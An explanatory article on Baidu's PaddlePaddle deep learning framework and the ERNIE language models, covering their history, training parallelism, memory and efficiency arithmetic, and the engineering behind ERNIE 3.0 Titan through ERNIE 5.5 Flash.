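# Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework and its ERNIE language models

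## What are PaddlePaddle and ERNIE, and how did Baidu come to build both?

PaddlePaddle is an open-source deep learning framework, software that programmers use to build, train and run neural networks. ERNIE is a family of language models. Baidu, the Beijing company behind China's leading search engine, develops both, and in Chinese it calls the framework Feijiang and the models Wenxin. Baidu's engineers used PaddlePaddle for years before the company open-sourced it in 2016, and the first ERNIE model followed in 2019. Baidu has since built a chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on the models, and argues that owning both the framework and the models makes the models cheaper to train and run.

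### What a deep learning framework does

A neural network is a long series of calculations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Some of the numbers are the input, such as a sentence converted into numerical codes. The others are the model's parameters, which start out random. Training adjusts them until the output is useful.

Training adjusts parameters the same way in a toy network as in a large one. Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and predicts w × x. With w = 2 and an input of 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes, is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so a larger w would lower the error. With a step size of 0.01, training raises w to 2.18 and the prediction to 6.54. Training a language model repeats this for millions or billions of parameters at once, over many thousands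 of steps, which is far too many derivatives to write out by hand. The programmer describes only the forward calculation, usually in Python. The framework records each operation and applies the chain rule backwards through the record to compute every gradient.

It also has to run those operations on chips. The same multiplication needs one low-level program on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and another on an Intel processor. A well-tuned program can be much faster than a carelessly written one while giving practically the same answer.

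A framework for large models must also spread the work over many chips. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the data, and the chips pool their gradients before each step. Baidu's *PaddlePaddle* (2019), a set of slides for developers, shows four GPUs working this way on tasks such as image classification and translation. To predict which advertisements people will click, Baidu instead used CPUs that read and update a shared store of parameters without waiting for one another. This lack of coordination does little harm because each example uses very few of a click model's enormous number of parameters, so two machines seldom change the same one. Baidu said the system could handle on the order of 100 billion parameters across hundreds of machines. That figure is not comparable with the size of a language model like the early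 ERNIEs, which use nearly every parameter in every prediction.

### From in-house tool to Feijiang

Baidu built PaddlePaddle to spread deep learning work over many machines, and the name is a contraction of "PArallel Distributed Deep LEarning". According to SiliconANGLE's *China's Baidu to open-source its deep learning AI platform* (2016), Baidu had been applying deep learning to image recognition, translation, search ranking and predicting advertising clicks. Intel, which supplied processors for PaddlePaddle and helped tune it, also says the original design centered on parallel training, with the goal of supporting large models for real products.

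Baidu (2016) announced PaddlePaddle's open-source release on 1 September 2016. It made an early version available immediately and promised full documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 September. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, pitched PaddlePaddle to programmers who wanted tools that were easy to learn, according to eWeek's *Baidu Open-Sources PaddlePaddle Deep Learning Platform*.

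PaddlePaddle had strong competitors when it launched. Google had released its framework, TensorFlow, in November 2015, and Facebook's PyTorch came out in September 2016, the same month as PaddlePaddle. All three do the jobs described above, but a model written for one does not run in another without changes. This still affects Baidu, which offers ERNIE 4.5, a model family from 2025, in separate PaddlePaddle and PyTorch versions, according to the download information in its *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base*.

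It is hard to establish how PaddlePaddle compared with its rivals in those years. In the 2019 slides, Baidu claimed faster parallel training on GPUs than similar frameworks but gave no timings. It also claimed that 30% of Chinese enterprises ranked PaddlePaddle among their top three frameworks but named no survey. In April 2019, the company announced PaddlePaddle's Chinese name, Feijiang, which Intel translates as "Flying Paddle".

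### ERNIE 1.0 and the masking of whole names

The first ERNIE paper appeared in the same month. It built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018 and that changed how researchers developed language software. Before BERT and its immediate predecessors, a team that wanted a program to classify reviews typically trained it on labelled reviews, which are expensive to collect. Google first trained BERT on a large body of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training, and then adjusted its parameters for each task with a modest number of labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning.

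Pre-training needs a task whose correct answers come from the text itself. BERT's main task is to predict hidden tokens (words, pieces of words or, in Chinese, single characters) from the rest of the text. The error for each hidden token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, pointed to a weakness in this exercise with a one-line example, "Harry Potter is a series of fantasy novels written by J. K. Rowling". Random masking might hide "Harry" and "K." The model can restore both from their neighbours, because "Potter" and "Rowling" all but give them away, and it need not learn anything about who wrote what. ERNIE's training went through three stages:

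- Masking of single units, as in BERT, with 15% of them hidden at random.
- Masking of whole phrases, so that "a series of" disappears together.
- Masking of whole named entities, so that "J.", "K." and "Rowling" all disappear and the best remaining clue is the title of the book.

The problem is worse in Chinese, where a name is normally several characters long and random masking often hides only some of them. The "knowledge" in ERNIE's full name, Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration, is at this point limited to where phrases and names begin and end, which language tools mark. The model is not given explicit facts.

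ERNIE beat BERT on all five Chinese tasks that Sun and colleagues tried, including by 1.2 percentage points on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. But the models differed in both masking and training text, which for ERNIE included Baidu's encyclopedia, news and discussion forums. A separate experiment on a tenth of the data isolates the masking better. Accuracy on XNLI rose from 76.8% when ERNIE masked only single characters to 77.3% when it also masked phrases, and to 77.6% when it masked entities as well. Using all the data raised accuracy to 78.4%, so the new masking and the tenfold increase in text each added about 0.8 points. In six published fill-in-the-blank examples, ERNIE got five right and wrongly gave Melbourne as the capital of Australia.

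The model was small, with 12 layers and the same dimensions as BERT's base version. Sun and colleagues gave no parameter count, but those dimensions and their vocabulary imply roughly 100 million parameters. They did not state what hardware they used, and PaddlePaddle appears in their paper only in the web address of the released code.

### ERNIE 2.0 and 3.0

Three months later, the team shifted its focus from masking to the choice of pre-training tasks. In *ERNIE 2.0*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) built seven, including predicting whether a word has a capital letter, putting shuffled passages back in order, and judging from search logs whether a title fits a query. In the shuffling task, the model chooses among all possible orders. If passages are split into at most three segments, there are 1! + 2! + 3! = 9 choices.

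A model trained on such tasks one after another loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Training on all of them together from the start avoids this but requires every task to be ready beforehand. When a new task is added, ERNIE 2.0 resumes training from the existing parameters on both the new task and the old ones, so a run might go from task A to A and B, then to A, B and C. Each task has a fixed number of training steps, which the method divides among the stages.

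Sun and colleagues reported that ERNIE 2.0 outperformed BERT and XLNet, another leading model of 2019, on 16 English and Chinese tasks. However, XLNet scored higher on the development set of MNLI, an English inference test, with 89.8% to ERNIE 2.0's 89.1%. The paper gives more engineering detail than its predecessor. The team implemented ERNIE 2.0 on PaddlePaddle and trained the base version on 48 Nvidia V100 GPUs and the large version on 64. They stored numbers in 16 bits to save memory and time.

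By 2021 the field had moved to far larger models, following OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scaled ERNIE up to 10 billion parameters. Almost all of them are in a shared 48-layer network, which has two small networks on top. One reads text in both directions and is used for understanding, while the other reads from left to right and is used for writing. A team with limited hardware could fine-tune a small network without changing the shared one.

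ERNIE 3.0 also learned directly from a knowledge graph, which was part of its 4-terabyte Chinese corpus. The graph held more than 50 million facts, each stored as a triple of two things and the relation between them. In training, the team paired a triple with an encyclopedia sentence that mentions both things, then hid either the relation or some words of the sentence. For the sentence about Harry Potter, the triple would be (Harry Potter, author, J. K. Rowling). The model has to work out a missing "author" from the sentence, and can use the triple to help restore missing words. The graph supplied about 0.7 billion of the corpus's roughly 540 billion tokens, although the team gave it ten times its natural weight for the understanding network.

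Sun and colleagues reported that ERNIE 3.0 beat the previous best models on 54 Chinese tasks, and that an English version ranked first on the SuperGLUE benchmark with 90.6%, compared with 89.8% for people. Many of the models it beat, including ERNIE 2.0, were much smaller, so the margins are weak evidence of how much the knowledge graph helped. CPM-2, a Chinese model with 11 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison. ERNIE 3.0 beat it by 1.2 points on a question-matching test and by 5.6 points on school arithmetic problems.

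The team trained ERNIE 3.0 on 375 billion tokens using PaddlePaddle and 384 V100 GPUs, six times as many GPUs as for the large ERNIE 2.0. With 10 billion parameters, the model no longer fitted on one GPU. Training with Adam, the optimizer they used, commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including gradients and running averages. That comes to 160 gigabytes for ERNIE 3.0, while a V100 has at most 32. The team therefore used parameter sharding, a technique they credited to earlier work, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the model.

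None of this is evidence that the framework gave ERNIE an advantage. Masking names and adding tasks are training choices that a programmer could also have implemented in TensorFlow or PyTorch. The three papers also did not compare training speed on PaddlePaddle with speed on another framework. One sign that the two efforts were drawing together by 2021 is that Dianhai Yu, whom Intel identifies as PaddlePaddle's technical lead, co-authored the ERNIE 3.0 paper but neither of the earlier two.

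### The models since 2019

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) describes Baidu's next model, which has 260 billion parameters. Baidu published neither a parameter count nor a technical report for ERNIE 3.5 and ERNIE 4.0, the models that ran its chatbot in 2023, so outsiders know less about them than about the models before and after them. They know equally little about ERNIE X1, a reasoning model from March 2025.

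ERNIE 4.5, which Baidu announced on the same day as X1, has a technical report and downloadable weights. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT* (2025) lists 424 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active for each token. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

Baidu's later disclosures vary in detail. It previewed ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025 (eWeek, *Baidu Unveils ERNIE 5.0, New AI Chips*, 2025) and described the model's design in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026). The ERNIE 5.0 size below comes from The Decoder. i-SCOOP gives ERNIE 5.1's size only relative to ERNIE 5.0's. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) gives exact figures again, and the later Preview version has the same architecture, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

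| Model | Date | Published size (parameters) | Framework in Baidu's technical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 1.0 | April 2019 | No count; dimensions of BERT base | Paper: PaddlePaddle, in the code link only |
| ERNIE 2.0 | July 2019 | No count; dimensions of BERT base and large | Paper: PaddlePaddle |
| ERNIE 3.0 | July 2021 | 10 billion | Paper: PaddlePaddle |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | Paper: PaddlePaddle |
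| ERNIE 3.5 | June 2023 | None | No technical report |
| ERNIE 4.0 | October 2023 | None | No technical report |
| ERNIE 4.5 | March 2025 | Up to 424 billion, 47 billion active | Technical report: PaddlePaddle |
| ERNIE X1 | March 2025 | None | No technical report |
| ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 (preview), January 2026 (release) | About 2.4 trillion, under 3% active | Technical report: none in the abstract |
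| ERNIE 5.1 | Spring 2026 | About a third of ERNIE 5.0's total and half its active parameters | Release announcement: PaddlePaddle, for reinforcement learning |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | 280 billion, 14 billion active | Release post: none in the introduction |

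## How did PaddlePaddle train and serve the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan?

ERNIE 3.0 Titan is the best-documented early case of Baidu adapting its framework and a model to each other. Baidu developed it with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and they launched it on 8 December 2021, according to Synced's *Peng Cheng Laboratory & Baidu Release PCL-BAIDU Wenxin* (2021). They trained it on Nvidia V100 GPUs at Baidu and on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips at the laboratory. Baidu's recent models have a different design and run on newer chips, but several of the methods below are still in use.

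### Why the model did not fit on one chip

Titan kept ERNIE 3.0's structure of a shared 48-layer network with two small networks on top. Nearly all the parameters are in the shared layers, and the dimensions in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* are enough to count them. Each token passes through the network as a list of d = 12,288 numbers. In every layer, an attention step draws in information from other tokens, using four d × d tables of parameters. A feed-forward step then expands the list to d_ff = 196,608 numbers and shrinks it back, using two tables of size d × d_ff. Leaving out some minor terms, the parameters in one layer come to:

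4d² + 2 · d · d_ff ≈ 0.60 billion + 4.83 billion ≈ 5.44 billion

Multiplying by 48 layers gives about 261 billion.

The feed-forward step is 16 times as wide as the hidden size d, where four times is typical. The team had wanted to keep raising d, but this would have enlarged the table that turns the network's final numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A larger table would have been hard to load on a 2021 server with eight 32-gigabyte cards, so they widened the feed-forward step instead.

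The team estimated that the parameters and optimizer state of a model the size of GPT-3 take up 2.1 terabytes, or 12 bytes for each of 175 billion parameters. At that rate, Titan needs 3.1 terabytes, the entire memory of 98 V100s. Training takes even more memory, because this figure leaves out gradients and intermediate results. *ZeRO* (2019), a Microsoft paper on training memory, breaks the usual 16 bytes per parameter into 2 for the 16-bit parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy and Adam's two running averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that count. At 16 bytes per parameter, Titan needs 4.2 terabytes, or 131 cards.

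Training also requires a lot of computation. The team estimated that 2,048 V100s running at half their peak speed would need 28 days to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Titan is about 1.5 times as large as GPT-3, so training it on the same text would take about 42 days.

### Four ways of dividing the work

PaddlePaddle combined four methods under the name "4D hybrid parallelism". Baidu adapted these methods largely from earlier work at Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

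Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several chips. If eight chips share Titan's feed-forward step, each stores 24,576 of the first table's 196,608 columns and computes that share of the intermediate numbers. It also stores the matching 24,576 rows of the second table and multiplies its share by them. Each chip then has a list of 12,288 partial sums, and the chips add their lists together in an operation called all-reduce. With the usual ring method, each of N chips sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the list, or 1.75 times for eight chips. Training repeats this exchange in every layer, so it is practical only over very fast links.

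Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into consecutive stages, each run by a different group of chips that passes its results to the next. If a whole batch of text went through at once, only one group would work at a time, so the framework cuts the batch into pieces and feeds them in one after another. With p equal stages and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each stage idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time, which is 19% for 16 stages and 64 pieces. Unequal stages waste more time because the faster ones must wait for the slowest.

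Data parallelism, which trains several copies of a model on different data, worked for Titan as it had for PaddlePaddle's early image models, except that each copy of Titan took up hundreds of chips.

These copies all hold the same optimizer state, which wastes memory. With sharding, each copy stores and updates only a slice of that state, then the copies exchange the new parameter values. With eight copies, the optimizer state falls from 12 bytes per parameter to 1.5, and the total falls from 16 bytes to 5.5. Baidu's version, Group Sharded, lets engineers choose the number of slices separately from the number of copies.

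Which chips should share which job depends mainly on how much data they must exchange. Baidu's cloud division gave estimates for models of this scale in an undated slide deck, *大模型时代的异构计算平台* ("A heterogeneous computing platform for the era of large models"):

| Method | What it divides | Data exchanged per chip | Where Baidu places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Tables within a layer | Hundreds of gigabytes, divided by the number of pipeline stages | Eight cards in one machine |
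| Pipeline | Consecutive layers | Megabytes | Across machines |
| Data | Training text | Gigabytes | Across groups of machines |
| Sharding | Parameters and optimizer state | Hundreds of gigabytes, divided by the number of pipeline stages | Eight cards in one machine |

This arrangement has lasted. In Baidu's current ERNIE documentation, an example for Ascend chips combines eight-way tensor parallelism with 16 pipeline stages.

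### How the framework compares layouts

A programmer could work out such a layout by hand for one model and one cluster, but would have to start again whenever either changed. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that automates much of this work, with Titan as one of the test cases.

The system takes a model written for a single device and labels each table of numbers with how to split it and where to put the pieces. In one example, a table of 6 rows and 8 columns is split into two blocks of three rows on GPUs 0 and 1, but the next multiplication needs it on GPUs 2 to 5. The framework detects the mismatch and adds the necessary transfers. Because the split and the placement are labeled separately, an engineer can move the same pieces to different hardware without rewriting the model.

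A second description gives the speed and memory of each chip in the cluster and the bandwidth and delay of each connection. A cost model combines the two descriptions to predict how long a training step takes and how much memory it needs at its peak. It takes the time for each calculation from a database of measurements, since the chip and the low-level program affect speed in ways that are hard to predict. It uses formulas to estimate communication time, because measuring every pattern would tie up the whole cluster. A planner then uses these predictions to search for a good layout.

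### The Ascend experiment

The layout that suited GPUs ran badly on the Ascend chips because of the model's smallest layers. Titan's two upper networks have 12 layers each and a hidden size of 768. Assuming a feed-forward step of ordinary width, each of those layers has about 7 million parameters, compared with 5.4 billion in a shared layer. Every operation on a chip, however small, takes some time to start. This overhead can take up most of a small layer's running time, though it hardly matters in a shared layer, and it was greater on the Ascend chips than on GPUs. The pipeline stage with the small layers fell behind, and the other stages had to wait for it.

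To fix this, the team spread the small layers over more of the pipeline. One copy of the model used 392 chips in the GPU layout and 480 in the new one. If tensor parallelism used the usual eight chips per stage, the pipeline grew from 49 stages to 60. That would fit one stage for each of the 48 shared layers, plus one stage for the small layers in the GPU layout and 12 in the new one. Baidu gave only the chip counts, so the stage counts are inferred, but they would explain how about 22% more chips could more than double the speed.

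With four copies of the model, going from 1,568 chips to 1,920 multiplied throughput by 2.17. That is 22% more chips, each doing about 1.77 times as much work. With a single copy, throughput rose by a factor of 2.19. Both baselines used PaddlePaddle's default setting, which Ao and colleagues labelled "Same as GPUs". The experiment therefore measures how much throughput a GPU layout loses on Ascend chips, and does not compare PaddlePaddle with another framework. It is also weak evidence for the automatic planner, because Ao and colleagues tested the cost model directly on two models that predict advertising clicks, and did not specify whether the planner or an engineer found the new layout for ERNIE.

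The team also had to change the training code. The Ascend chips were slow when the size of a calculation varied, as it does when one passage has five hidden tokens and the next has eight. The engineers padded every list of hidden tokens to a fixed length and multiplied the errors in the padding by zero. In a list of 12 with five real entries, the seven zeros make the average error too small, so the code multiplies the average by 12/5.

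Ao and colleagues also reported 91.7% "weak scalability" on 1,920 chips. A weak scaling test increases the work along with the hardware. The team kept the tensor and pipeline splits fixed and went from one copy of the model on 480 chips to four copies on 1,920, with four times as much text in each step. Throughput rose to 3.67 times its original level, which is 91.7% of the fourfold increase that perfect scaling would have given. Most of the 8.3% shortfall came from coordinating the copies.

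Training can scale well and still be slow. The two speedups above imply that the default layout scaled at about 92.5%, slightly better than the new one, although it was less than half as fast. The share of the chips' theoretical peak that a run achieves is a more useful measure, but Ao and colleagues reported it only for GPT models on V100s. Their largest GPT model, with 146 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, reached 48.65%. That was respectable for 2021, but the run used a more uniform model and different chips.

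Training runs of this size also need to be able to continue after hardware failures. During Titan's training, the team saw GPU memory errors and sudden drops in communication speed. PaddlePaddle could automatically replace a faulty machine and resume from a saved state. Ao and colleagues described three kinds of saving: an emergency save when the program detects an error, frequent backups in memory, and less frequent copies to permanent storage. They reported that in a month of Baidu's ordinary production work, the system cut the number of failed long jobs that had to run again by 34.49%.

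### Serving the full model

Serving a model requires no gradients or optimizer state, but Titan's parameters alone take up 522 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than 13 Nvidia A100s with 40 gigabytes each can hold. Baidu therefore divided the model again in Paddle Serving, PaddlePaddle's software for answering requests online. The model ran as a pipeline of stages across machines, and the GPUs within each stage split each layer through tensor parallelism. Generating each new token takes one pass through the whole pipeline.

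vLLM (2025), the team behind a widely used serving program, explains that tensor parallelism can shorten the wait for an answer because several GPUs read their parts of the model from memory at the same time, but it needs fast connections between them. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data and mainly makes room for a larger model. Baidu's engineers also merged small operations and used lower-precision numbers to speed up each card. They published no response time or cost per request for the full model, so readers can't judge how efficient the service was. Baidu's newer serving software still divides large models across several machines, and PaddlePaddle's *multi node deployment* guide gives an example in which 16 GPUs on two machines share one ERNIE 4.5 model.

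### Teaching small models during training

For many tasks, the full model's gains hardly justified that much hardware. After fine-tuning, Titan scored 90.55% on LCQMC, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, while ERNIE 3.0 had scored 90.38% with one twenty-sixth of the parameters. Titan's advantage was larger without fine-tuning. On one fill-in-the-blank test, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 74.6%. Titan was still in training when the paper reported these results.

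Baidu also used distillation, an alternative that required less computation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". Engineers normally finish training the teacher, then run it over a large body of text again to produce examples for the student. Baidu trained Titan and its students at the same time. Each time Titan processed a batch for its own training, the students used the same calculations to take one training step towards imitating it. The students' errors had no effect on Titan's parameters.

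What the students copied was attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the others. If Titan divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two tokens and a student divides it equally, the error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08, and it falls to zero when they match. Two complications followed:

- Earlier research had found that very small models learn poorly from very large ones. The team placed a 24-layer "teacher assistant" in between, which learned from Titan and taught the students.
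- In each layer the feed-forward step comes after attention, so matching attention in a student's last layer would leave the final feed-forward step untrained. The team added a temporary extra layer, whose attention depends on that step, and removed it before fine-tuning.

The five students had between 14 million and 110 million parameters. The largest averaged 87.3 on five Chinese language tasks, compared with 85.5 for the base version of ERNIE 2.0, which has the same number of layers and runs at the same speed. A six-layer student scored 85.6 at twice that speed. The smallest was 8.5 times as fast but scored 80.4, below BERT's 83.1.

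Synced reported that the developers advertised a compression rate of 99.98% with "comparable performance" at the launch. That leaves about 52 million parameters, closest to the size of the six-layer student. That student scored 87.5% on LCQMC, three points below Titan, and was four points behind on a test of finding answers in documents. None of the five tasks tested the students on generating text, which was half of Titan's purpose.

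Baidu later released three models distilled from Titan, with 280 million, 110 million and 74 million parameters. Peng Cheng Laboratory converted them from PaddlePaddle to PyTorch and published the PyTorch versions on OpenI, its code-sharing site. These versions scored higher than the originals in eight of 12 comparisons, which covered three models on four tasks, and were never more than 0.6 points lower. Differences in fine-tuning may explain some of the gains, but the small models clearly worked well without PaddlePaddle.

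## How are the ERNIE models from 4.5 onward trained and served?

ERNIE 3.0 Titan used nearly all of its 260 billion parameters for every token. Baidu's flagship models since ERNIE 4.5 are mixtures of experts, which store far more parameters than they use on any one token. This design reduces computation but makes training and serving more complicated for the framework, and much of the engineering Baidu has described since 2025 deals with those complications.

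### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary network, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer sends the token only to the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT* reports that each token in the 300-billion-parameter ERNIE 4.5 text model uses eight of 64 text experts and 47 billion parameters in total. The model therefore does less than a fifth as much arithmetic per token as ERNIE 3.0 Titan, although it has more parameters.

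The memory needed for training does not shrink in the same way, because the system has to hold every expert, whether or not a token uses it. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 4.8 terabytes, compared with 4.2 for Titan. The framework therefore places the experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. In every layer, each token's numbers travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Engineers cannot plan this traffic in advance because the routes depend on the text.

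Another difficulty is that some experts receive far more tokens than others. Suppose 8,000 tokens are each sent to eight of 64 experts, an average of 1,000 tokens per expert. If one expert receives 3,000, its chip takes about three times as long as the average, and the other chips have to wait. It also has to store three times as many intermediate results and may run out of memory. To even out the load, ERNIE 5.0 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash add an adjustable number to each expert's score. Training lowers this number for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

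### ERNIE 4.5 and the 47% figure

Baidu released the weights of ten ERNIE 4.5 models in mid-2025, as TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) reported. During training, Baidu kept expert parallelism inside each machine, where links are fastest. It also used a pipeline schedule designed to save memory and "fine-grained" recomputation, which discards selected intermediate results and recalculates them to compute the gradients.

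Part of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, known as FP8, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and which recent Nvidia chips can multiply about twice as fast. But FP8 is too imprecise for some calculations. A common 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to 2, while the 16-bit format BF16 has 128. In that 8-bit format, adding an update of 0.01 to a parameter of 1 would leave it at 1, because the next available value is 1.125. Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping sensitive quantities, such as the master copy of the parameters, in more bits.

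Baidu summarized the efficiency of the run as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own computation:

MFU ≈ (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

The 6 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, plus about twice as much work to compute the gradients. The formula leaves out some of the work in attention, and it does not count recomputation because that only repeats earlier work.

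TechNode reported Baidu's figure as up to 47%, and Baidu's release text, *ERNIE 4.5*, gives it for pre-training the largest language model in the family. Converting it into speed requires assuming a chip, such as the Nvidia H100, which has a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. 47% of that is 465 trillion. Each token takes 6 × 47 billion = 282 billion operations, so each chip would process about 1,650 tokens per second. The H100's 8-bit peak is twice as high, so 47% of it would mean about 3,300 tokens per second.

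The 47% figure was easier to reach if Baidu did much of the multiplication in 8 bits but divided by the 16-bit peak. It is still a respectable result, since PaddlePaddle's largest GPT test in 2021 reached 48.65% with a uniform model, which is much easier to spread over chips. But MFU only measures how well a run used its hardware, and another framework might have done as well or better with the same model.

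### Serving ERNIE 4.5

The 300-billion-parameter model takes up 600 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Baidu's example commands run it on 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or on eight after converting the parameters to 8 bits. Baidu also developed 4-bit and 2-bit versions, whose parameters take up about 150 and 75 gigabytes by the same arithmetic.

Two bits can distinguish only four values, very few for a parameter. Baidu's method uses convolutional codes, borrowed from telecommunications, in which each output depends on several earlier bits as well as the newest ones. A parameter can therefore take more than four values while adding only two bits to the file. Rounding always loses some information, so by "lossless" Baidu can only mean that the model's answers hardly get worse.

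Baidu also reads prompts and generates answers on separate groups of chips. When reading a prompt, the chips process many tokens together, so they do a lot of arithmetic with each parameter they fetch from memory. When generating an answer, they produce one token at a time and spend much of their time fetching parameters. If both jobs share a chip, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating the jobs avoids this but can leave one group idle when demand changes, so Baidu's system lets chips switch roles.

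### ERNIE 5.0

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes training as "built upon PaddlePaddle". ERNIE 5.0 has about 2.4 trillion parameters and handles text, images, audio and video. Baidu trained it with 4-way tensor parallelism, 12 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism, and sharded the optimizer state. For long texts, Baidu added context parallelism, which divides each sequence among chips.

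If each of the 12 pipeline stages has its own group of 64 chips, as is usual, one full set of experts occupies 768 chips. Each chip then holds roughly 3.1 billion parameters, or about 50 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, before any sharding across further copies of the set.

Baidu reduced waiting in the pipeline with virtual stages, which give each group of chips several separate slices of the network instead of one continuous block, so work reaches the last group sooner. For example, with 12 stages and a batch split into 48 pieces, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle 19% of the time. Two slices per group would cut that to about 10% but would require more transfers.

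During training, the traffic between experts ran on DeepEP, an open-source library from DeepSeek, one of Baidu's Chinese competitors.

Some systems discard tokens when an expert receives too many, but Baidu kept them all, so uneven routing sometimes exhausted a chip's memory, especially early in training. The engineers changed PaddlePaddle's memory allocator to track the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients and move some of them off the chip only when a request for memory fails. A chip with enough memory loses no time on transfers.

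The allocator also deals with fragmentation. A chip with 10 gigabytes free in separate 2-gigabyte gaps may be unable to store a 6-gigabyte table. Baidu split large requests into smaller ones and built automatic defragmentation on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

### FlashMask

ERNIE 5.0's mix of media also complicated attention. A word can attend only to earlier tokens, since the model could otherwise use the token it is supposed to predict, but parts of an image can attend to one another in both directions. A mask records which tokens can attend to which, and a full mask for a sequence of 131,072 tokens has about 17 billion entries.

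FlashMask, which Baidu developed, stores much less. For each token it records where the stretches of tokens that may not draw on it begin and end. This takes at most a few numbers per token, and the chip can skip blocks of pairs that the mask rules out entirely. Baidu's technical report gives three gains:

- The attention operation ran up to 200% faster than with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for custom masks.
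- Training as a whole ran more than 20% faster.
- With context parallelism, performance was 80% better than with the solution in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software.

The first two figures are compatible. If 200% faster means three times the speed, attention would have to take up a quarter of the original training time for the whole run to gain 20%. These figures are among the few published comparisons between Baidu's training software and the tools its rivals use. However, they cover only one operation, and Baidu chose FlashMask for a case where it considered FlexAttention weak, when masks differ among the samples in a batch. The 20% gain comes from a better attention program, which a PyTorch team could also write.

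### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, Baidu improved ERNIE 5.0 with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating answers took more than 90% of the time. A few very long answers could hold up a whole batch, but training on whichever answers finished first would have favored short ones, which usually came from easier questions. Baidu's system starts generating answers for later batches while it waits, but still trains on the questions in their original order.

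In a mixture-of-experts model, serving and training software may round numbers differently, and even a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. The model being trained then differs slightly from the one that produced the answer. Baidu used the same FP8 operations for training and serving, and had training reuse the experts chosen during generation. It built the reinforcement learning system for ERNIE 5.1 on PaddlePaddle and reported that an optimized version halved a measure of the mismatch, according to i-SCOOP. Controlling both the training and serving code plausibly makes the mismatch easier to reduce, although teams that use open-source software can also change both.

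### Elastic training and the 6% claim for ERNIE 5.1

Baidu designed ERNIE 5.0's pre-training to produce smaller models as well as the full one. It varied the network at random during training:

- With a probability of 25%, it used fewer layers.
- With a probability of 20%, it offered the router only some of the experts.
- With a probability of 20%, it sent each token to fewer experts than usual.

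If these draws were independent, training used the full configuration 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. The model thus learned to work with parts of the network missing. Baidu reported that a version with 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones performed nearly as well as the full model. Separately, cutting the number of experts per token to a quarter made generation more than 15% faster, with a small loss of accuracy.

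ERNIE 5.1 has about a third of ERNIE 5.0's total parameters and half its active ones, which makes it very close to that reduced version. Baidu put its pre-training cost at 6% of the cost for industry models of similar scale. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026) credits the elastic method, which let Baidu extract the model from ERNIE 5.0. But the 6% leaves out most of the computation, which Baidu had already done for ERNIE 5.0, as The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* points out.

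If pre-training a model of ERNIE 5.1's size from scratch costs 100 units, and cost rises in proportion to active parameters, ERNIE 5.0 would cost about 200, and training the two separately would cost about 300. With the elastic method they would cost about 206, a saving of 31%, assuming that the method added nothing to the cost of ERNIE 5.0. That would still be a substantial saving for a company that wants both models, but it is about a third of the advertised 94%. Outsiders cannot check the advertised figure because Baidu has not released the weights. The saving comes from a training method that does not depend on PaddlePaddle.

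### ERNIE 5.5 Flash

Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens. The model has 14 billion active parameters, so the formula above gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. On 2,000 H100s, this would take 35 days at 47% of the chips' 16-bit peak, or 41 days at 40%.

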